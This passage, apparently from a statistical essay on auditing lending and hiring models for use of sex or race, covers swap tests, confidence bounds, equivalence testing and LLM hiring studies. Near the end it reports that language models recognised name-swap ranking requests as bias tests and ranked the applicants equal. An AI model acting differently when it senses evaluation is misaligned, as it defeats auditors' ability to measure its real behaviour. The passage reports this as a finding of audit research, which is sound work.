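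The table now has two entries for each profile, one for women and one for men. Let m₁ and m₀ be the chances of repayment for women and men, and let s₁² and s₀² be the noise variances, which for a yes-or-no outcome are m₁(1 − m₁) and m₀(1 − m₀). If independent tosses fill the two entries, the squared difference between them averages (m₁ − m₀)² + s₀² + s₁². Multiplying by p(1 − p), where p is the share of women in the profile, and averaging over Z gives

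gap in the second population = original gap + E[p(1 − p)(s₀² + s₁²)]

A valid upper bound must exceed the original gap by at least about the last term. If A and Z determine the target, both noise variances are zero and so is the term. With equal numbers of women and men and the same noise variance for both, the term is half that variance. For the borrowers who all repay with probability 0.9, it is 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045, the same gap that a 42-point difference between women and men in every profile would produce. The excess is smaller than for age, where a long column of entries reproduces all of the scatter, because two entries are often the same.

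The gap could be larger than it is with independent tosses, because the sample never includes both entries for the same profile, so we can't tell from it how they are related. Suppose the woman and the man with the same profile never both default in the table. Each sex still repays 90% of the time, but the entries now differ in 20% of profiles instead of 18%, and the gap is 0.05. This is the largest gap possible at these repayment rates, because two entries can differ only if one of them is a default. So if every profile has equal numbers of women and men, a quarter of the sum of the two default rates is an upper bound on the gap, before allowing for sampling error.

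The gap can be even harder to bound for human decisions. Suppose a loan officer approved half the women and half the men in every region of Z, according to the records. The officer might be deciding at random, in which case the gap is zero. Or the officer might favor the woman in half of all exact profiles and the man in the other half, following a rule too intricate to detect from the records, in which case the gap is 0.25. An auditor who has only the records can't rule out either case, and so can't improve on the bound of 0.25 that holds for any yes-or-no decision.

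### What changes when cases repeat

If the table determined repayment, two women with the same profile would always have the same outcome. If each instead repays independently with probability 0.9, their outcomes match only 82% of the time. Comparing people with the same profile can therefore distinguish noise from an erratic rule.

For the hundred borrowers with the same Z, the four-point difference between women's and men's repayment rates has a standard error of about six points. The 95% upper bound on the size of the difference is about 14 points, so the upper bound on the gap within this profile is about 0.005. With 10,000 borrowers in the same proportions, the bound on the gap falls to about 0.0006, close to the estimate of 0.0004. The bound approaches the true gap as the number of borrowers grows.

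Lee and Barber show how often inputs must repeat for valid intervals for the conditional mean to shrink toward zero length. If M combinations of inputs are equally common, n records contain about n²/(2M) pairs with the same inputs. When M is much larger than n², the data almost never contain such a pair, and the intervals can't shrink toward zero. When M is much smaller than n², the shortest possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which can be small even if M is larger than n and most combinations never appear in the data.

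For 10,000 records, the threshold is around 100 million combinations. Ten inputs with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and if these were equally common, the expected number of matching pairs would be 0.005. But Lee and Barber point out that most combinations may be extremely unlikely in real data, so the effective number of combinations can be much lower.

Their interval starts from a guess at the conditional mean, which can come from any algorithm. For each combination that occurs at least twice, the method squares the difference between the average outcome and the guess, then subtracts the amount expected from chance. The total shows how far off the guess is. The interval widens as this error grows, so it remains valid even when the guess is bad.

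An auditor could adapt this to bound the gap. The gap is the smallest mean squared distance from the true conditional mean that any function of Z can achieve, so if the guess ignores sex, its mean squared distance is an upper bound on the gap.

### What smoothness and sparsity buy

Rounding incomes to the nearest thousand would create repeats, but the auditor would then measure the gap for rounded profiles. That gap is close to the original gap only if the chance of repayment changes little within each bracket. This is plausible for repayment, since a tiny difference in income is unlikely to decide whether a borrower defaults. It is a less safe assumption for a bank's decisions, which may change abruptly at a cut-off.

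With an assumption of this kind, the auditor can use near repeats instead of exact ones. Lee and Barber cite a standard result that, for a conditional mean with d inputs and a known degree of smoothness β, intervals can have a length proportional to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of records. A β of 1 roughly means that the auditor knows a limit on how steep the function can be. For that β and a million records, this factor is 0.01 with one input and 0.32 with ten. Halving the factor for ten inputs would take 4,096 times as many records.

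Assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few inputs matter, makes d smaller. If the auditor knew that only two of the ten inputs mattered, the factor would be about 0.03. But the auditor can hardly assume that sex isn't one of the two, because that is the claim being audited.

The data can't be used to estimate the limit on steepness. Lee and Barber note that no method achieves these lengths when the degree of smoothness is unknown. This is because, as the table shows, records that look perfectly smooth could also have come from an erratic rule.

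### Intervals from fitted regressions, and their failure at zero

Zhang and Janson believe that Williamson and colleagues were the first to give confidence intervals for the gap. Williamson and colleagues estimate it with leave-one-covariate-out importance, the difference in mean squared error between regressions fitted with and without A, and add a margin based on the normal distribution.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that such intervals usually require the regressions' errors to shrink at a rate of about n^(−1/4). A fitted regression's mean squared error is the noise plus its mean squared distance from the true conditional mean. If the distance shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its square shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate for ordinary sampling error, and becomes negligible by comparison. Under the smoothness result above, this requires β to be greater than d/2. With ten inputs, the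 conditional mean would need roughly five derivatives, which is a strong assumption for data on borrowers.

If the condition holds and the gap is well above zero, the interval gives a genuine upper bound. But the normal approximation breaks down at zero. It relies on the influence function, which describes how much each record shifts the estimate, to a first approximation. For the gap, that function is

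(T − E[T|Z])² − (T − E[T|A,Z])² − gap

When the gap is zero, the two conditional means are equal, so the function is zero for every record. The estimated standard error then shrinks toward zero, and the remaining error doesn't follow a bell curve.

The usual upper bound can be too low when the true gap is just above zero. In a single profile with equal numbers of women and men, the gap is a quarter of the squared difference d between their averages. The usual standard error for the estimated gap is proportional to the estimated d, so if that estimate happens to be near zero, the upper bound is too. When the true d is 1.5 standard errors from zero, a nominal 95% upper bound covers the true gap only about 84% of the time. In this case, the problem can be fixed by bounding d first and then squaring it, as in the calculation for the hundred borrowers. This works because d can be positive or negative,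 so zero isn't at the edge of its range.

With many profiles and fitted regressions, the available remedies differ in what they deliver.

Williamson and colleagues themselves address this by **splitting the data**. They estimate the two mean squared errors on separate sets of records, so the sampling errors no longer cancel and the standard error stays above zero. This gives an upper bound, although Zhang and Janson note that it still requires the inputs as a whole to have some predictive value. The bound is also loose. With 10,000 records, noise like that in the borrower example above and accurate regressions, the upper bound would typically be about 0.008 when the true gap is zero, equivalent to an 18-point difference between women and men in every profile. In simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with 100 inputs and a linear target, splitting was the only method that failed to keep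 false alarms at 5%.

**Variance inflation** also gives an upper bound. It adds c/√n to the usual limit, where c is a constant that the analyst chooses. Verdinelli and Wasserman set c to the standard deviation of the outcome, which is 0.3 for the borrowers. With 10,000 records, that adds 0.003, equivalent to an 11-point difference. The regressions still have to be accurate.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a smaller addition that shrinks faster than 1/√n, to detect more variables. Their argument for the faster rate assumes a linear model, normally distributed inputs and an irrelevant variable. This is enough for a test of irrelevance, but it doesn't establish that the resulting limit covers small positive gaps. When they tried an addition proportional to 1/n on breast cancer data, the test was so conservative that it detected no important variables. That is a serious drawback for a scientist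 looking for important variables, but for an auditor it would only mean certifying less often.

**Paired nonparametric tests** avoid the normal approximation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues compare a model's error on each real record with its error after redrawing A from people with similar Z. If A adds nothing, the real value should give the smaller error about as often as the redrawn one. A sign test or Wilcoxon test checks this. At any sample size, the false-alarm rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the distance between the estimated and true distributions of A given Z. On the breast cancer data, this test did find important variables. But it gives only a p-value for the hypothesis that A is irrelevant, not an upper bound on the gap.

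The estimate behind that test is **doubly robust**, which means that if A is irrelevant, the estimated importance tends to zero when either the redrawing is accurate or the fitted model has learned to ignore A. This helps researchers who want to discard useless variables. An auditor needs the reverse guarantee, that a zero estimate implies a small gap. Double robustness doesn't provide it, because a fitted model that ignores A gives an estimate of exactly zero however large the true gap is.

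Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) extend the idea of working with the difference before squaring it in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*. They study which variables predict how much a patient benefits from a treatment, and treat a variable's importance as a function that can be positive for some patients and negative for others. Estimating this function directly is often too hard, so they replace its value for each patient with a weighted average over similar patients. The smoothed version has a usable normal approximation even when the variable is irrelevant. With suitable weights, it is zero only if the original function is zero.

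This gives a valid test and a confidence set for the smoothed function, but no upper bound on the gap, because smoothing can shrink a large, erratic function to nearly zero. In the table with independent tosses, women's and men's outcomes differ in 18% of profiles, but the differences go both ways and cancel among neighboring profiles. The smoothed function is therefore close to zero, even though the gap is 0.045.

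## What upper bound can be computed on the output of a fixed model?

When the target is a fixed model's own score, there is no noise. Two applicants with the same A and Z always get the same score, so E[Var(T|A,Z)] is zero and an upper bound no longer has to exceed the gap by that amount. Zhang and Janson point out this exception to their theorem but do not pursue it, because they are interested in noisy outcomes.

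With repayment, the auditor sees one outcome for an exact profile and can't find out what a person of the other sex with the same profile would have done. A lender's model, like repayment, is a table with one entry for each combination of A and Z, but anyone who can query the model can read the entries for both sexes.

Some models make random choices, which makes their output noisy again. Aufiero and Janson treat the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, as one more input in Z, so the model is deterministic again.

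The auditor then has to keep the seed fixed while changing A. Suppose a model ignores sex and approves each applicant with probability 0.9. If every run uses a fresh seed, 18% of swaps change the decision, so the model appears to use sex. Fresh seeds can also hide a model's use of sex. With the earlier rule that combines sex with a coin toss, only half of all swaps would flip the decision. An auditor who can't set the seed can still run each case many times and compare the approval rates for the two values of A. This bounds the difference in people's chances of approval, but it would not detect the coin-toss rule, which gives both sexes the same approval rate.

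### Bounding the gap from logs

As with repayment, an auditor who has only logs can bound the gap by the mean squared error of any predictor that doesn't use the protected attribute. For a score, that error contains no noise, so the error of the best such predictor equals the gap.

Suppose the lender hands over 10,000 logged scores with the complete Z for each applicant. The auditor fits a predictor of the score from Z on half of them and tests it on the other 5,000. Its typical error is 0.02, so the squared errors average 0.0004, and suppose their standard deviation is 0.0006. The 95% upper confidence bound on the gap is

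0.0004 + 1.645 × 0.0006/√5,000 ≈ 0.00041

If every profile has equal numbers of women and men, a gap of that size corresponds to a shift of about 0.04 in every woman's score. For the borrowers who all repay with probability 0.9, no valid bound on the repayment gap could reliably go below about 0.045, which is more than a hundred times the first gap.

Almost all of this bound comes from the predictor's error rather than the sample size. A better predictor, with a typical error of 0.005, would lower the bound to roughly 0.000025, which corresponds to a shift of 0.01. But if the lender added 0.06 to every woman's score, no function of Z could have a mean squared error below 0.0009.

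The calculation doesn't require the distribution of A given Z, and anyone can supply the predictor, including the lender, as long as no one used the test records to choose it. An auditor may fail to learn a complicated scoring rule from 5,000 examples even if the rule ignores sex, and the bound will then be too high to be useful. That failure hurts the lender, but the lender can fix it by supplying the model itself with A set to 0 for everyone. If the model ignores sex, this predictor reproduces every score exactly.

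The normal approximation behind the 1.645 can fail to account for rare, large errors. A group of profiles that covers one applicant in 5,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test half. But for scores between 0 and 1, the model's use of sex in that group can add at most 0.25/5,000, or 0.00005, to the gap.

For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can count how often the blind predictor's decisions differ from the model's. The blind predictor uses only Z, so it gives women and men with the same profile the same decision. Wherever a swap would flip the model's decision, the predictor must therefore disagree with the model about either the women or the men. If every profile has equal numbers of each, the swap rate is at most twice the disagreement rate, so 2% disagreement limits it to 4%, before allowing for sampling error. If the numbers are unequal, this bound may not hold.

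### Adding a surrogate

We can't tell from the blind predictor alone whether its remaining error is due to sex or to a poor fit. Aufiero and Janson get upper and lower bounds by using a surrogate, a fast approximation of the model that takes all the same inputs, including A. They had engineering simulations in mind, where one run can take days.

Write f for the model, g for the surrogate and g̅(Z) for the surrogate's average over A among people with the same Z. The two bounding functions, written here for the gap itself, are:

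- **Upper:** u = E[(f(A,Z) − g̅(Z))²]
- **Lower:** ℓ = u − E[(f(A,Z) − g(A,Z))²]

The upper bound, u, is the attribute-blind bound again, with g̅ as the predictor. The gap always lies between ℓ and u, and both equal the gap if the surrogate is perfect. This follows from splitting the surrogate's error into two parts, its error about the average score in each profile and its error about how far women's and men's scores lie from that average. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the surrogate's total mean squared error. The mean square of the first part equals the amount by which u exceeds the gap, and the mean square of the second equals the amount by which ℓ falls short of it.

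A surrogate that is wrong about sex therefore doesn't loosen the upper bound, as long as it gets each profile's average right. This helps an auditor who wants to clear a model.

Suppose the mean squared error is 0.0010 for g̅ and 0.0001 for g. Before allowing for sampling error, the gap is between 0.0009 and 0.0010, so the model uses sex. If both errors were 0.0004, the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.0004, and the auditor would need a better surrogate to narrow that range.

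The full algorithm estimates the total-order Sobol index, which is the gap divided by the variance of the score:

1. Fit the surrogate on separate data, or obtain it from elsewhere.
2. For each record, redraw A one or more times from people with the same Z, run the surrogate on each draw and average the results. This approximates g̅(Z).
3. Compute the squared difference between the model's score and that average, less a small correction for the limited number of draws. Compute the squared difference between the model's score and the surrogate's, and the squared distance of the score from its overall mean.
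4. Average each of the three over all records, combine them into estimates of ℓ and u divided by the variance, and move each outward by 1.96 standard errors. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

For a two-valued attribute, step 2 needs no random draws, because g̅(Z) is p g(1,Z) + (1 − p) g(0,Z). If the auditor uses the wrong p, this average is still a function of Z, so the upper bound remains valid.

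As the number of records grows, the interval covers the true index at least 95% of the time, whatever the quality of the surrogate. The interval's width approaches the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the variance of the score.

Aufiero and Janson tested this on Hymod, a small model with five uncertain inputs that predicts river flow from rainfall. Their better surrogate had an error of about 1% of the output's variance. With 100 runs of Hymod, the interval for the fast reservoir coefficient was 0.467 to 0.757. The standard method, which runs Hymod on pairs of cases, gave 0.116 to 0.758. For the slow reservoir coefficient, the upper bound was 0.102, compared with 0.228 from the standard method.

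Much of the surrogate method's advantage comes from using the same 100 runs for all five inputs. The paired method needs six runs for each set of comparisons, so 100 runs yield only about 16 sets. An auditor interested only in sex would need two runs per case with the paired method, so the surrogate's advantage would be smaller.

At the smallest sample sizes, the intervals' coverage for one input fell below 95%, though never below 80%. Intervals from the surrogate alone were far worse. For the soil moisture input, the weaker surrogate gave a very narrow interval around roughly twice the true value, and with large samples that interval never contained the true value. Auditors who replace an inaccessible model with a substitute, as Coots and colleagues had to, run the same risk unless they check the substitute against the real outputs and widen their bounds to account for its error.

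A second application is closer to auditing from logs, because Aufiero and Janson had 80,000 recorded runs of CBM-Z, a model of atmospheric chemistry with about 100 inputs, but no working copy of the model. They used a neural network as the surrogate, and its error was about 6% of the variance. Most inputs seemed to have almost no effect, yet their intervals ran from zero to about 0.06. Lowering that upper bound would have required a better surrogate rather than more recorded runs.

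### Swapping the attribute and counting flips

An auditor who can query the model can do much better. The auditor draws n applicants at random from the population, runs the model on each one with both values of A, and counts how many decisions flip. A randomly drawn applicant's decision flips with probability q, the swap rate, so the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

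If no decision flips, the upper bound takes one line. The probability of seeing no flips is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of q at which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. When there are some flips, the same logic gives the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Cases swapped | No flips | 1 flip | 5 flips |
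|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.035% |

These bounds hold at every sample size and for every model, regardless of how many inputs there are, whether the rule is smooth or erratic, or how many women share a profile with men. The only statistical assumption is that the cases are a random sample of the population that the certificate describes. If the lender had 30,000 applicants last year, the auditor can swap all of them and know last year's swap rate exactly. The auditor then needs a confidence bound only for other applicants.

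Galhotra and colleagues used a test of this kind on a decision tree whose designers had tried to prevent gender discrimination. Changing gender changed 11.27% of its predictions, although the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. For an attribute with more than two values, their program tries the other values and counts the case as soon as one changes the output.

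The same method works for scores if the auditor counts how often a swap moves the score by more than a small amount, such as 0.01. Suppose this never happens in 3,000 cases. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of applicants have a change larger than 0.01, and their squared change is at most 1. For everyone else, the squared change is at most 0.0001. The average squared change is therefore at most about 0.0011.

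#### From the swap rate to the gap, but not back

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap is at most a quarter of the swap rate, because p(1 − p) is at most a quarter. The gap equals that maximum when every profile is balanced. After 3,000 swaps without a flip, the upper bound on the gap is about 0.00025.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a low swap rate, because the gap shrinks when women and men rarely share a profile. If a model approves every woman and rejects every man, and each profile is either 1% or 99% women, four times the gap is about 4%, but the swap rate is 100%. To bound the swap rate using the gap, the auditor has to divide the gap by the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the share of women in a profile, and that value may be zero.

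Many decisions can also change when the gap in the score is small, even if every profile is balanced. If a lender subtracts 0.002 from women's scores, the gap is one in a million. But if half of all applicants score less than 0.002 above the cut-off of 0.85, a swap can change the decision for all of them. An auditor who wants to limit changed decisions should therefore count them directly.

### How a normal interval collapses to zero

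Many auditors would instead compute the bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimated swap rate. The usual standard error is √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n), where q̂ is the share of the n cases that flipped. When no case flips, q̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. The formula then gives a 95% guarantee that the model never uses sex, even if the sample had only ten cases.

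Suppose swapping the protected attribute changes the model's output in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The probability that 3,000 swaps produce no changes is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. The normal "95%" upper bound is then zero, which is below the true rate, so it fails about three times out of four. The bound can also fail when the sample contains a change. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has at most one change about 20% of the time, and the bound is below the true rate whether there is one change or none.

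*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the same collapse in tests of language models, where a model may answer every question in a small set correctly. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) The paper notes that such perfect results may be rare in practice, but an auditor expects the equivalent result, no flips, from a model that ignores sex. The approximation can also fail with more than a few hundred cases, the limit given in the paper's full title, because its accuracy depends on the expected number of flips rather than the number of cases.

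The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, but the exact bound seems better for a certificate. After a clean sample, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 2.7/n. A swap rate just above that would produce a clean sample 6.7% of the time, which favours the lender slightly compared with the 5% the auditor promised.

The normal margin of error collapses to zero in published audit tools. The program by Galhotra and colleagues keeps testing until this margin falls below a limit the user sets. If no output has changed, the margin is zero, so the program stops as soon as it reaches its minimum number of tests. The paper reports swap rates below 0.01% for several systems and concludes that the program can "verify" that many of them do not discriminate. To support a figure below 0.01% with 99% confidence, an auditor would need about 46,000 swaps with no change in output. The program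 also generates inputs uniformly at random from a description of the valid ones, so its rates describe that artificial population rather than a bank's customers.

The surrogate algorithm has the same weakness. If the auditor uses the model as its own surrogate and every redrawn case gets the same score, every term in the upper bound's numerator is zero, so the bound is zero.

### Certification as an equivalence test

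The earlier rule certifies a model only if the upper confidence bound falls below the tolerance. Statisticians call this an **equivalence test**. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one. Under this rule, a model whose swap rate is at or above the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With a tolerance of 0.1%, the smallest sample that can certify a model is 2,995 swaps with no flips. A model with a swap rate of 0.01%, well within the tolerance, would fail that audit about a quarter of the time. If the auditor plans for about 4,740 swaps and allows one flip, the same model passes 92% of the time, with the same protection against bad models.

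The auditor has to fix the plan in advance. If a lender whose model is exactly at the tolerance can repeat the audit on ten new samples and publish the best result, its chance of a certificate rises from 5% to 40%. Adding cases after a flip until the bound falls low enough also inflates that chance.

*Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) also sets a tolerance, but its test presumes that the model is within it unless the data show otherwise. The method alters each person's record step by step, in ways that the auditor considers irrelevant to the decision, and looks for changes that increase the model's error. It then averages the ratio of the new error to the old one. The null hypothesis is that this average is at most 1.25, and the test rejects it only if the lower confidence bound is above 1.25.

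They tried it on four models that predict income, training each ten times. For an ordinary neural network, the lower bound averaged 3.68, and the test rejected fairness every time. For a model trained to treat similar people alike, the lower bound averaged 1.02, and the test never rejected fairness. The paper describes this model as one "we found individually fair". But a low lower bound does not limit how unfair the model could be. An equivalence test would have compared the upper bound with 1.25, and they could have computed that bound from the same data.

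Even that would not have been enough, because the search for harmful changes may stop before it finds the worst ones. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in general to guarantee that a search won't miss an unfair model, and they recommend searching for as long as the budget allows. An attribute-swap test needs no search when the attribute has two values, because there is only one alternative to try.

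#### Who sets the tolerance?

Maity and colleagues take 1.25 from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They take the reciprocal of 80%, which allows a person's error to grow by at most a quarter.

This gives the number an origin outside the audit, but the rule compares groups' selection rates and has no obvious bearing on how often a model may change its decision because of someone's sex. If an auditor applied the 20% to swap rates, a model that changed one decision in five would pass. Regulation B doesn't provide a percentage either, because it is a flat prohibition.

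A tolerance for direct use is therefore better seen as a limit on what the audit might have missed than as an amount of legally permitted discrimination. It makes sense to set it by the number of people affected. If a lender handles two million applications a year, a swap rate of 0.1% means 2,000 decisions that depend on sex. A regulator that finds this too many can ask for 0.001%, or 20 decisions. Meeting that limit takes about 300,000 swaps without a flip, which would cost very little for most credit models. The lender should not choose the limit, because it gains from a higher one.

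A model can pass within the tolerance and still use the protected attribute. If one decision in 5,000 flips, the upper bound is about 0.095%, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.1%. But the flip proves that the fixed model uses sex, so the auditor should report it along with the pass.

### Use confined to small groups

A model can have a low overall swap rate and still rely heavily on a protected attribute in a small group. Suppose a model ignores sex except among applicants over 75, who make up 0.5% of the population, and swapping sex changes one in five decisions in that group. The overall swap rate is then 0.1%.

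A sample with no flips still limits the swap rate within a group. The overall rate is at least the group's share of the population times the rate within the group, so the rate within the group is at most the overall rate divided by that share. After 3,000 swaps without a flip, the swap rate is at most about 10% in any group that makes up 1% of applicants, and about 1% in any group that makes up 10%. These limits all follow from the same overall bound, so they hold for every group at once, including groups that someone thinks of after the audit. For a group that makes up only 0.1% of applicants, however, the limit is 100%.

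To learn more about small groups, the auditor has to sample them separately. Each additional bound is another chance to be wrong, so each needs a stricter standard. One simple method is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of groups. With 50 groups, the bound for a clean sample becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/n), or about 6.9/n instead of 3/n. With 3,000 clean swaps in each group, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the swap rate is below 0.23% in all 50.

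Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a more refined method for overlapping groups, such as women, people under 25 and women under 25. It bounds the average of any measure of how a model treats people, in every group simultaneously. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original records, with replacement, to see how much the results vary. The largest deviation across all groups in each new sample determines the width of the bounds. The method can handle infinitely many groups, such as all ranges of income, if the collection of groups isn't too complex.

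They distinguish between flagging a group, which reports that the model treats it badly, and certifying that the model treats it acceptably. They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag. They limit the expected proportion of flags that are false and the probability of issuing even one false certificate.

The developer of COMPAS had offered statistical evidence that there was no significant racial bias in how often people labelled high-risk reoffended. Cherian and Candès instead computed a bound on the racial difference. With 90% confidence, the reoffending rate among Black defendants labelled high-risk was at least 1.87 percentage points higher than among white defendants with the same label. At that confidence level, the bound rules out a lower rate for Black defendants, which a non-significant difference could not do.

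Their guarantees apply to large samples. In one simulation with a permitted error of 10%, at least one certificate was false in 14.5% of trials with 100 records, 17% with 400, and 9.5% with 1,600. Certifying small groups also takes a lot of data. In another simulation, the method certified only 14.5% of the groups it should have when given 100 records, and 71% when given 1,600. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which builds on this work, also warns of the statistical uncertainty in extremely small groups.

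The bootstrap is unreliable when a swap test finds no flipped decisions, because no resample can contain a flip either, so the estimated variation is zero and both bounds shrink to zero. Cherian and Candès's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the measure varies within at least one group. An auditor who finds no flips should therefore use the exact binomial bound, corrected for the number of groups.

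### Proofs that cover every input

No sample can exclude a rule that affects one applicant in a billion, or one that affects only a profile no applicant has had yet. To exclude such rules, the auditor has to prove that f(0,z) = f(1,z) for every z that the model can take as input.

An auditor can test a very simple model exhaustively. If Z consists of six inputs with ten possible values each, there are a million profiles, and two million runs are enough to test every profile with both values of the protected attribute. With 20 such inputs, the same approach would take about six million years at a million runs per second. Galhotra and colleagues therefore call exhaustive testing infeasible for any nontrivial software and use sampling instead.

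**Formal verification** replaces the runs with reasoning about the model's formula. A program called a solver searches for a profile z at which f(0,z) and f(1,z) differ. It either returns one, which the auditor can check with two queries, or proves that none exists. How hard this is depends on the type of model:

- In a logistic regression where sex appears in a single term, the proof is a glance at one coefficient. The model ignores sex if and only if that coefficient is zero.
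- In a single decision tree, the solver looks for two end points with different outputs that a woman and a man with the same Z could reach. A tree with 100 end points has fewer than 10,000 pairs to check.
- In a sum of a thousand trees, or a neural network, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Solvers rule out many of them at a time, but on a large model the search may never finish, and an unfinished search proves nothing.

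A completed proof has no confidence level and needs no tolerance. It also doesn't depend on who applies, so it remains valid if the lender moves into a new market. Its strictness can be a drawback, because a single unrealistic profile is enough to refute non-use. The earlier lender that lowers scores only when sex and title disagree would fail, although it treats real women and men alike. The auditor could restrict the search to realistic profiles, but would then have to define them and defend the definition. In this case, requiring sex and title to agree would also make the claim trivially true, because sex could never change while the title stayed the same.

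The easiest proof is to show from the code that A is not an input, which requires no sampling or solving. If the program that computes the score never receives the sex column, changing that column can't change the score. The same holds for a model that receives the column but never reads it, such as a set of trees in which no branch splits on sex. An auditor can confirm this by listing the branches, even if there are thousands.

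This check works in only one direction. A model may read sex and still give outputs that don't depend on it, for example if one term adds 0.3 for women and another subtracts it. Finding A in the code is therefore a reason to run a swap test or a solver, not proof that A affects the output.

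## What weakens the certificate when a real system is audited?

The swap test assumes that the model has an input for sex that the auditor can change, that the tested cases are a random sample of the people the certificate covers, and that the auditor is querying the model that makes the real decisions. At least one of these assumptions often fails in audits of deployed systems.

### Attributes spread through a text

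Some employers and lenders now give applications to large language models, which read them as text. A résumé usually has no field for race or sex, but names, pronouns, clubs and schools can signal them. The auditor therefore has to choose which words to treat as A and which as Z, and many audits change only the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of job applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs across 6,006 real job postings, answering yes or no on whether the employer should call each applicant. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every newer model either showed no significant difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

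The paper also counts the pairs in which only one applicant got a yes, and these counts give the swap rate.

| Model | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | White minus Black, in points | Swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |

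Gao and colleagues classify GPT-5.4-mini as showing no racial gap, yet its answers changed more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's when the name was changed. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap, even though its answers changed least often of the four models. As in Joshi's recidivism study, the significance test only compares changes in one direction with changes in the other, so it can't detect changes that cancel out.

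Race may not explain all of the 7.4%. A model might respond to particular names, so that two White names would also get different answers, or give different answers to the same text on different runs. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers across runs.

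An auditor can measure both effects by running each application again, once with the same name and once with another name from the same group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did the same-name rerun for nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Two summaries of the same résumé shared slightly fewer words when the names differed than when only the random seed did. The names therefore had an effect beyond noise, although no group consistently benefited.

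Subtracting the rerun rate from the swap rate slightly understates the name's effect, because a random change sometimes cancels a change the name caused. If 5% of answers changed on a rerun and 7.4% changed when the name was swapped, and the random changes were independent of the name, the name would change about 2.7% of answers rather than the 2.4% that subtraction gives.

#### A null result with upper bounds

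Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer credit and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. They also computed upper bounds on the differences, which most studies with null results don't do. For hiring, any difference between Black and White names was at most 0.084 points on a five-point rating scale, just inside the tolerance of 0.090 they had set beforehand. To test their method, they planted known differences in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

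This is the right kind of test for a certificate, but it bounds an average, in which opposite effects can cancel. It also rests on only 12 basic applications in each field, combined with 40 pairs of first and last names. Even if none of those names had changed any hiring decision, and the 12 applications were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of applications in which the name matters would be 22%.

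The most obvious way to run such a test is to ask a model to rank applications that are identical except for the name, but equal ranks reveal little about how the model treats names in ordinary use, because it may recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave models four such applications to rank, with ties allowed, and the models always ranked them equal. The models did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked what these requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality.

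#### Signals other than names

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. In a copy of each, they replaced only the area's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan region, using figures from a mostly White area in the same region. Four small open models judged both versions.

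Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas in New York, but 34.0% of the matched versions. Income could explain some of that difference, since the areas' relative incomes matched only to within 10%. Lenders had denied all of the original applications, so the rates don't describe mortgage applicants in general.

Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for denying the version from the minority area, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. An audit of its decisions alone would have missed this difference.

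Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, changed several signals of gender at once. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and its instructions. However, the male versions also described the applicant in words such as "decisive", and the female versions in words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with identical descriptions, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the difference where their effect was detectable.

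#### What no change would show

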